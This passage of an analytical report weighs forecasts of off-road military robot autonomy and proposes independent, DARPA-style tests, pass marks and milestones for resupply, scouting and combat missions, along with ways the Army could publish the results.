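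The last part of the reply draws on forecasts about AI in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

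Forecasts of AI progress can be wrong by decades, as they were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The field's long record of failure at such problems was a poor guide to how soon AI would solve them.

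Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts for that year mostly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their worst miss on any test was on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

### Which gains reach rough ground

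The forecasts Todd scored were mainly about benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, and none of the results he discusses involves a robot or a vehicle. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so fast progress on computer tasks has not always led to fast change elsewhere.

Some of the progress carries over. Better vision models should help a vehicle tell grass from rock and spot an opening in a distant treeline. They may also help it infer hazards it can't see directly, such as a ditch marked by a line of reeds. But to handle muddy water and wet clay, the vehicle still needs experience on the terrain where it will operate, or it must be cautious enough to drive around them.

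AI also helps developers write software faster. Todd reports that forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, and that AI reached that level in April. An autonomy company can use such systems to write code and search its logs for errors.

Field tests then become the slow part. Suppose they take 40 percent of the time needed to develop a driving system, and AI makes everything else five times faster. Development then takes $0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52$ of the original time, so it goes only about twice as fast. The 40 percent is a guess, but field tests would limit the speedup whatever their exact share. A program that attempts a proof can fail a thousand times overnight with little consequence, but a ten-ton vehicle that fails in a bog needs a crew to pull it out, and the team may have to wait until spring for similar mud.

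A team would also have to drive 427 km without an intervention to show that a vehicle is reliable enough to scout unaided on a 15 km mission. Showing this separately for 20 combinations of ground, weather and light would take about 8,500 km, eleven times what RACER's buggies covered in the three experiments for which distances are public. A major change to the software would mean repeating at least some of that driving.

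Simulation could reduce the burden, but the National Research Council warned that simulations mean little unless their models are accurate enough, and that the data to build those models was lacking. Deep mud and wet clay are still hard to simulate well. Progress on self-driving cars is of limited help. Ethan Stump of the Army Research Laboratory told the U.S. Army that much commercial autonomy software assumes things the Army can't count on, such as roads.

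### A fair base rate

A base rate is how often similar forecasts have come true, but it is hard to decide which forecasts are similar. The State of AI Report, an annual review, says that 33 of its 69 past predictions came true and another 13 partly did. That would be a generous base rate for forecasts about off-road military vehicles, because its authors don't have to make a vehicle work on rough ground, and they predict only a year ahead, choose their own questions and grade their own answers.

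The five failed vehicle forecasts are much closer to the claims in this dispute, but five failures are too few to show that the chance of success is zero. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The chance of success is then one in seven if the five failures were independent, and one in four if they were related enough to count as only two. One in five, which lies between these, is a fair starting point for a dated promise of cross-country autonomy, such as a scout that can drive 15 km alone.

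How far the new methods should raise that one-in-five chance is a matter of judgement. Learned perception and private money address two of the old complaints, and the general record of AI suggests that progress can come sooner than experts expect. But field testing is still slow, and the best published driving results cover very short distances. Doubling the odds seems about right, which raises the chance to one in three. Someone who gives the new methods more credit might triple the odds, for a chance of a little over 40 percent. Breaching and supply runs near friendly troops should get better odds because they are much easier for the software.

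These are the chances of meeting a date, and a forecast that misses its date may still come true later. The Council gave the Donkey seven years, but it took 21 years, three times as long, for a vehicle to reach even the Donkey's 40 km/h as a top speed. Todd found that what AI company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months, also up to three times as long. One vehicle and one rule of thumb are limited evidence, but they suggest that what a confident forecast promises may take roughly one to three times as long as stated. James Crowell's five years for fully unmanned units would then become five to 15 years, or 2031 to 2041.

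The history of missed dates justifies starting at odds of about four to one against this time being different, but it should count for little once someone publishes good measurements. A vehicle that needs help every 50 km on average would get through 427 km without any only about once in 5,000 attempts, while one that needs it every 1,000 km would manage it about two times in three. A clean run of that length, over varied ground that was new to the software, would therefore be more than 3,000 times as likely with the better vehicle.

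## Tests and milestones that would settle the dispute

A clean drive of 427 km would change many minds, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand on the terrain, the help allowed and who would score the test. Otherwise the losing side could explain the result away. More than twenty years ago, DARPA ran tests that avoided most of these arguments, and they are still the best model for a new test.

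### How DARPA tested robots in the early 2000s

The program was called PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics). *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments run by a group independent of the developers. The teams knew little about the courses in advance and couldn't rehearse on them. The robots' operators couldn't see the courses until testing was over, so they couldn't choose waypoints based on obstacles they had already seen.

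The robots made 296 runs and covered 130 km in 110 hours, or about 440 m per run at 1.2 km/h. During the program, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22. By the end, the most reliable system typically drove 90 percent of the distance by itself in desert, at 2.4 km/h. If a typical takeover lasted 50 m, there was one every 500 m. These figures make it clear that no army could have used such a machine as a scout.

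The evaluators also found that data sent over the radio uplink, which normally carries the operator's commands, fell by a factor of 46 per unit of distance, while data coming back from the robots fell by a factor of only 3. Measuring the uplink is a good check for hidden help from the operator, because an extra waypoint adds to the traffic even if nobody logs it as an intervention.

Developers can accept such a test. Kelly, Stentz and colleagues (2006), in *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*, describe Carnegie Mellon's entry in PerceptOR. They call the testing rigorous and say it encouraged developers to build robots suited to real field conditions.

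Later DARPA programs kept parts of the method. According to Schmittle (2025), *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty*, a thesis from one of the RACER teams, the LAGR program gave ten university teams identical robots so that they could concentrate on software. RACER combined standard vehicles with courses the teams had never seen. Schmittle also thanks Scott Fish and Mike Perschbacher, who helped write the PerceptOR paper, for their part in creating RACER, so DARPA has had people who know how to run such a test.

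### Choosing the missions and the pass marks

The pass mark should depend on the mission, because a robot good enough to carry water may be useless as a scout. The marks below, for three jobs, are judgements. An army could choose others, but it should choose them before the first run.

| Job | Mission | Success rate needed | Mean distance between interventions this implies | Runs | Pass | Clear failure |
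|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply | One robot carries a load 8 km | 80% | 36 km | 30 | 2 failed runs or fewer | 11 or more |
| Scouting | One robot travels 15 km | 90% | 142 km | 61 | 2 failed runs or fewer | 11 or more |
| Fighting alongside tanks | Four robots advance 10 km and at least three arrive | 90% | 65 km for each robot | 61 | 2 failed attacks or fewer | 11 or more |

The supply run that Overland AI reported from Fort Polk was eight kilometres long. Soldiers can usually reach a stuck supply robot, so a failure mostly causes delay. If 80 percent of runs succeeded, soldiers would have to go out on one run in five. A stranded scout is harder to recover, and even with a 90 percent success rate, one mission in ten would strand one. The Marines are paying about $1.5 million for each vehicle, so these losses would average about $150,000 per mission.

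The figure for tanks is lower than the one for scouting because a unit can lose one robot in four and still attack. If it needed all four to arrive, each robot's mean distance between interventions ($M$) would have to be 380 km. Both figures assume that the robots get stuck independently, which is doubtful when all four reach the same ditch. Testers should therefore count whole attacks instead of inferring the result from $M$. Speed is the hard part of this job because a robot of about ten tons would have to keep up with tanks averaging 28 km/h.

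Twenty-nine scouting runs without a failure would be enough to show a success rate of at least 90 percent, but a vehicle that really succeeds 98 percent of the time would fail that test 44 percent of the time. A test of 61 runs with two failures allowed would provide equally strong evidence, and the same vehicle would fail it only 12 percent of the time.

The test should also be able to show that the sceptics are right. Eleven failures in 61 runs would show with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below 90 percent. Three to ten failures would leave the question open, and the two sides should agree in advance to accept that.

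The scouting test totals 915 km per company. The Army already has twelve Polaris MRZRs for comparing software. If one company used four at once at 20 km/h, the driving would take about 12 hours. The Army could feasibly run the test, even with extra time for night runs and breakdowns.

### Running it fairly

The evaluators should draw start and finish points by lot after the companies have handed over their software. The draw should include fixed shares of open ground, woods and wet ground, so that no company gets an easy set. Each company should drive a route only once, and no company should follow another's wheel tracks. This takes a lot of land, probably at two or three sites. When a robot fails, a soldier in the same model of vehicle should try the route. If the soldier can't get through either, the run doesn't count.

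*System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) offers layouts for purpose-built courses that a tester could use to check particular skills before the main trial. But companies could train for a published layout.

The testers should also describe the ground so that later trials can be compared with theirs. In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability*, Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers are evasive about where they tested their robots. In their protocol, a robot runs through its full range of speeds and turns while researchers measure how far its movement departs from the commands. They did this with two robots on asphalt, grass, gravel, ice, mud and sand. If testers repeated the protocol at every site, readers could tell whether the mud in a 2028 trial was as slippery as the mud in a 2027 trial. The larger robot weighed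 only 470 kg, so heavier vehicles would need their own measurements.

Companies will want to retrain their software on site. According to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, DARPA used the last RACER experiment to validate rapid retraining for new terrain. The fair solution is to hold two rounds, the first with software that has no data from the area. In the second, each company would get one day to collect data on neighbouring ground that friendly troops might hold, and would then drive new routes.

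An intervention needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. Schmittle explains that in RACER, a safety intervention happened when a person or a low-level system had to step in because the robot was endangering itself. That definition suits research, but it is too broad for a military test because it includes cases where the robot's own emergency brake stops it short of a tree and it then drives on without human help. It is also too narrow, because a robot that circles harmlessly in a clearing may never endanger itself, yet it will not arrive. Schmittle notes that current monitors often miss this kind of failure.

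The test should count any help a person gives the robot after setting its destination, including adding a waypoint, restarting the software or opening a gate. It should also have a time limit, such as twice the average time soldiers take on similar routes. The evaluators should record all data sent to the vehicle, as in PerceptOR. If a safety officer must stop a run because somebody wanders onto the range, the robot can repeat it, but the rules should list such exceptions beforehand.

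The evaluators should have no vehicle to sell and no program to defend. PerceptOR's government team drew people from engineering firms, a research institute and a national laboratory, and a similar mix would work now. A run should count once the robot has its destination, and the evaluators should publish the outcome even if the company gives up after 100 m.

The history of DARPA's Grand Challenge suggests that a published failure would not ruin companies, as they may fear. In March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 228 km desert course and none finished. Eighteen months later, Stanford's car Stanley completed a 212 km course and won $2 million. Many of the participating researchers went on to found self-driving car companies.

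### Eight milestones

The main test measures whether a robot arrives. An army also needs to know how fast it gets there, how many people it takes to operate it, and how it performs in bad conditions.

| Measure | Conditions | Pass mark | Reason for the mark | Who could run it | What the result would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between interventions | Unfamiliar ground, all runs counted | 36 km for resupply, 65 km alongside tanks, 142 km for scouting | These give the success rates above | Independent evaluators | A pass should convince sceptics for that job; a clear failure would refute claims that the technology is ready for it |
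| Average speed, including stops | Soldiers drive the same model on similar routes | Half the soldiers' speed for resupply, 80% for scouting, 28 km/h alongside tanks | A slow scout is exposed for longer, and tanks can't wait | The same evaluators | A failure would show that reliability came from excessive caution |
| Robots per operator | Four robots, eight hours, no chase crew | One operator keeps three moving on average | This would make Lieutenant General Rasch's goal of four robots worthwhile | An Army unit with outside observers | A pass would answer the complaint that robots take more labour than they save |
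| Night, mud, snow and dust | A separate test in each | The resupply mark in every one | An average would hide a robot that is helpless in mud | Army test sites in several climates | A failure would limit the optimists' claim to the other conditions |
| GPS and radio jammed | Jamming from start to finish | The scouting mark, unchanged | A scout may have no way to call for help | A range with jamming equipment | A pass would greatly weaken the case for relying on remote control |
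| Getting free | Staged dead ends, soft ground and shallow ditches | Frees itself half the time and reports the rest within five minutes | Halving the interventions doubles $M$ | Independent evaluators | A failure would support sceptics who doubt that robots can work far from troops |
| Missions completed in force-on-force exercises | The same enemy also faces remote-controlled robots | At least as many missions, with fewer operators | Otherwise remote control is the better buy | A combat training centre | A failure would show that good driving isn't enough |
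| Continued use by a brigade | Six months after the vendor's engineers leave | At least half the earlier weekly distance, with soldiers doing the repairs | Soldiers stop using equipment that costs more effort than it saves | The brigade, with an outside audit | A pass would be hard for sceptics to dismiss; a failure would suggest that the earlier success depended on experts |

The army could reach the mark for one job years before the mark for another. A vehicle with an $M$ of 40 km would meet the resupply mark, but it would finish a 15 km scouting run alone only 69 percent of the time. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore name the job.

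The easiest milestone in the table is probably the number of robots per operator. At 20 km/h with three-minute rescues, an $M$ of about 5 km is enough for one operator to keep three robots out of four moving on average. But the operator has to make those rescues remotely, because if a second soldier is following in a truck, the ratio is no longer one to four.

Jamming is hard to test because safety rules require an emergency stop that works by radio. Evaluators can leave one frequency clear for the stop and count any use of it as a failed run, unless it was for one of the listed exceptions. The test should also cover radio silence. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who led the Army's work on combat vehicles until 2024, told Breaking Defense that robots and their control vehicles could go quiet for parts of a mission and exchange only occasional messages. Satellite links would extend the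 range, but Major General Glenn Dean worried that they could add more than 250 milliseconds of delay and make soldiers overcorrect. A robot that needs only a few messages per hour would largely avoid problems from radio silence or satellite delay.

Mud and dust can cause failures in several parts of the software, so it helps to know which one failed. Hudson, Cagle and Jayakumar tested obstacle avoidance in rain, dust and soft ground, partly with a real vehicle and partly in simulation. They used the simulation to study how the conditions affected perception, planning and control separately. That is a good way to find out why a robot failed, but whether it passes should depend on how it performs in real mud.

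Samson and colleagues describe a robot that tended to sink in deep snow and could get so stuck by turning too sharply that only people could free it. The staged traps should therefore include ground where the wrong attempt to escape leaves the vehicle more stuck.

Mobility Engineering's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* describes a force-on-force exercise at a training centre in Germany. The resident opposing force used experimental robots against a visiting unit while the Army collected technical data and soldiers' opinions. The Army could repeat these measurements as the resident force faced new visiting units. The force's operators would soon know the ground, so the results would be better evidence of how well robots survive an enemy than of how well they find a way through new country.

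The last milestone, the slowest but perhaps the most persuasive, is a brigade still using the robots six months after the company's mechanics have left. In 2002 the National Research Council found that unmanned systems required many more technicians than crewed ones. Expert mechanics were still important in RACER, where Schmittle thanks two colleagues for fixing the robot every time the team crashed it. If a brigade keeps using the robots without that help, it has presumably found them worth the trouble.

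### Evidence that would settle little

Completing a 1 km demonstration without help is only weak evidence that a vehicle has an $M$ of 142 km rather than 5 km, because a vehicle with the higher $M$ would succeed 99 percent of the time and one with the lower $M$ 82 percent. A failure would be far more informative, since it is about 26 times as likely with the lower $M$.

Speed records mean little without a human driver on the same ground for comparison. Stanley averaged about 31 km/h in 2005, faster than an Abrams tank's usual pace across country, but it drove on desert trails. Schmittle also describes a 2006 program in which a robot averaged nearly 13 km/h over 20 km of desert. That is faster than the 9 km/h average DARPA cited in 2020 for complex ground, but the desert may have been much easier to cross.

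Hours driven are an even worse measure, because a slower vehicle takes more hours to cover the same distance. PerceptOR's robots took 110 hours to drive 130 km. RACER's buggies would have covered that distance in about eight hours at the average speed they reached in March 2023.

Contracts such as the Marine Corps award that Seck reported come too early to show much about reliability. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs had immature technology when they entered the Defense Department's route for rapid prototyping and fielding between 2018 and 2025.

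### Tests already planned

Several trials could provide better evidence soon.

| Event | Timing | What the organisers would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Army comparison of driving software on MRZRs | Under way in August 2026 | Runs, distance and interventions for each company, and soldiers' times on similar routes |
| GroundBreaker 1, Camp Grafton, North Dakota | Planned for mid-October 2026 | Which robots drove themselves, how far and with how much help |
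| Arctic supply experiments, Camp Ripley, Minnesota | In preparation in December 2026 | The same counts, with temperature, snow depth and the share of driving on packed trails |
| First deliveries of the Marines' resupply vehicles | Early 2027 | Distance and interventions per month once the company's engineers have left |
| Army trial of infantry resupply robots | Early 2027 | Missions started and completed, and how often soldiers went out to help |
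| Demonstrations of a missile launcher that can drive without a crew | Talisman Sabre exercise, 2027 | How much of the driving was off road and who was steering |

The MRZR comparison comes closest to the test described above. Michael Rose of the Army's autonomy office told Breaking Defense that it continued RACER's search for "the best you can do in off-road autonomy". A vehicle's best performance doesn't show how reliable it is, so the Army should report the results of every run. Rose would not discuss upcoming purchasing decisions. Naming a winner would not replace those results.

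The Camp Ripley experiments are part of an event called Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening, according to Peck. They could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence, because the best published result for snow covers only 1.4 km, with one intervention. The resupply test would need 30 runs of 8 km, or 240 km in total.

Cold will also cause failures unrelated to finding a route. Breaking Defense's *Better mobility ‘key’ to Army operations* (2024) reports that Arctic temperatures can reach minus 60 degrees Fahrenheit (minus 51 Celsius), and that cold can freeze sensors, fuel and batteries. A mission should count as failed whether the robot stops because its battery died or because it got stuck in a snowdrift. The Army should still record the cause, because a battery failure and software that can't recognise a drift need different fixes. Camp Ripley is a long way south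 of the Arctic, so the Army would need to repeat any success there farther north.

According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army evaluates Ox robotic vehicle in winter conditions*, the maker of the Ox calls it "a dependable wingman". Readers could check that claim if they knew how many kilometres the Ox drove in snow and how many times it needed help.

GroundBreaker 1 should already have taken place, but no results seem to be public. Harper reports that a robot needed to be capable of only one of several kinds of mission, including reconnaissance, supply, bomb disposal and guarding a perimeter. A vehicle could do very well at some of these without driving far, so a list of successful companies would be weak evidence about cross-country autonomy.

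The launcher, called CAML-Lite, is to combine missile fire with autonomous resupply, according to Shephard's *US Army seeks CAML-Lite autonomous launcher prototypes for 2027 live-fire trials*. Its demonstrations will probably attract more attention for the missiles than for the driving. The Army's less glamorous projects, which Shephard lists as breaching, medium-weight cargo and fuel distribution, may produce better data because they all involve routine trips that soldiers could count.

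### If the Army won't release the results

The obvious objection is that the Army will keep its data secret, partly for good reasons. An enemy who learned that a robot couldn't see narrow ditches in snow could dig them to stop it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and program offices may want to avoid embarrassment.

But a few totals would reveal most of what outsiders need without telling an enemy where to dig:

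- how many runs the robots started, and how many they finished without help
- the total distance and the number of interventions
- their average time compared with soldiers driving the same model
- how much of the distance was on roads or tracks
- whether the software had trained in the area

Suppose the Army reported only that a robot had started 61 runs of 15 km over unfamiliar, roadless ground and finished 57 without help. Readers could calculate that its true success rate was very probably above 85 percent. This result would fall just short of proving the robot fit to scout, but it would be strong evidence that it could handle shorter supply runs. The Army could withhold the site, the sensor settings and the causes of the four failures, and identify the companies only as A, B and C.

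At a minimum, the Army could publish the rules and the pass mark before the trial, then report only "passed", "failed" or "undecided" for each job. This would leave out the detail about weather and terrain, but readers would still learn more than they have from most of the exercises since 2023.

More than this has been published about other military programs. PerceptOR's evaluators published their results in a robotics journal. Federal law requires GAO to review the Pentagon's major programs every year, and its July 2026 report covers 104 of the most expensive ones, including a hypersonic missile for the Army. None of the Army programs it assesses individually is a ground robot, presumably because the contracts are too small. Congress could ask GAO for a separate page on ground robots.

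The Pentagon could also publish the figures where it sells the vehicles. Harper describes an online Drone Marketplace for military buyers. Its section for ground robots was still under construction in August 2026. If each listing included the robot's mean distance between interventions in a standard test, a brigade could compare robots before ordering one.

If the government does nothing, a company could hire independent evaluators and publish the results itself. We can infer little now from a company's failure to publish, because almost none of its competitors publish either. Once one company released good figures from a fair test, customers and investors would start asking the others for theirs.
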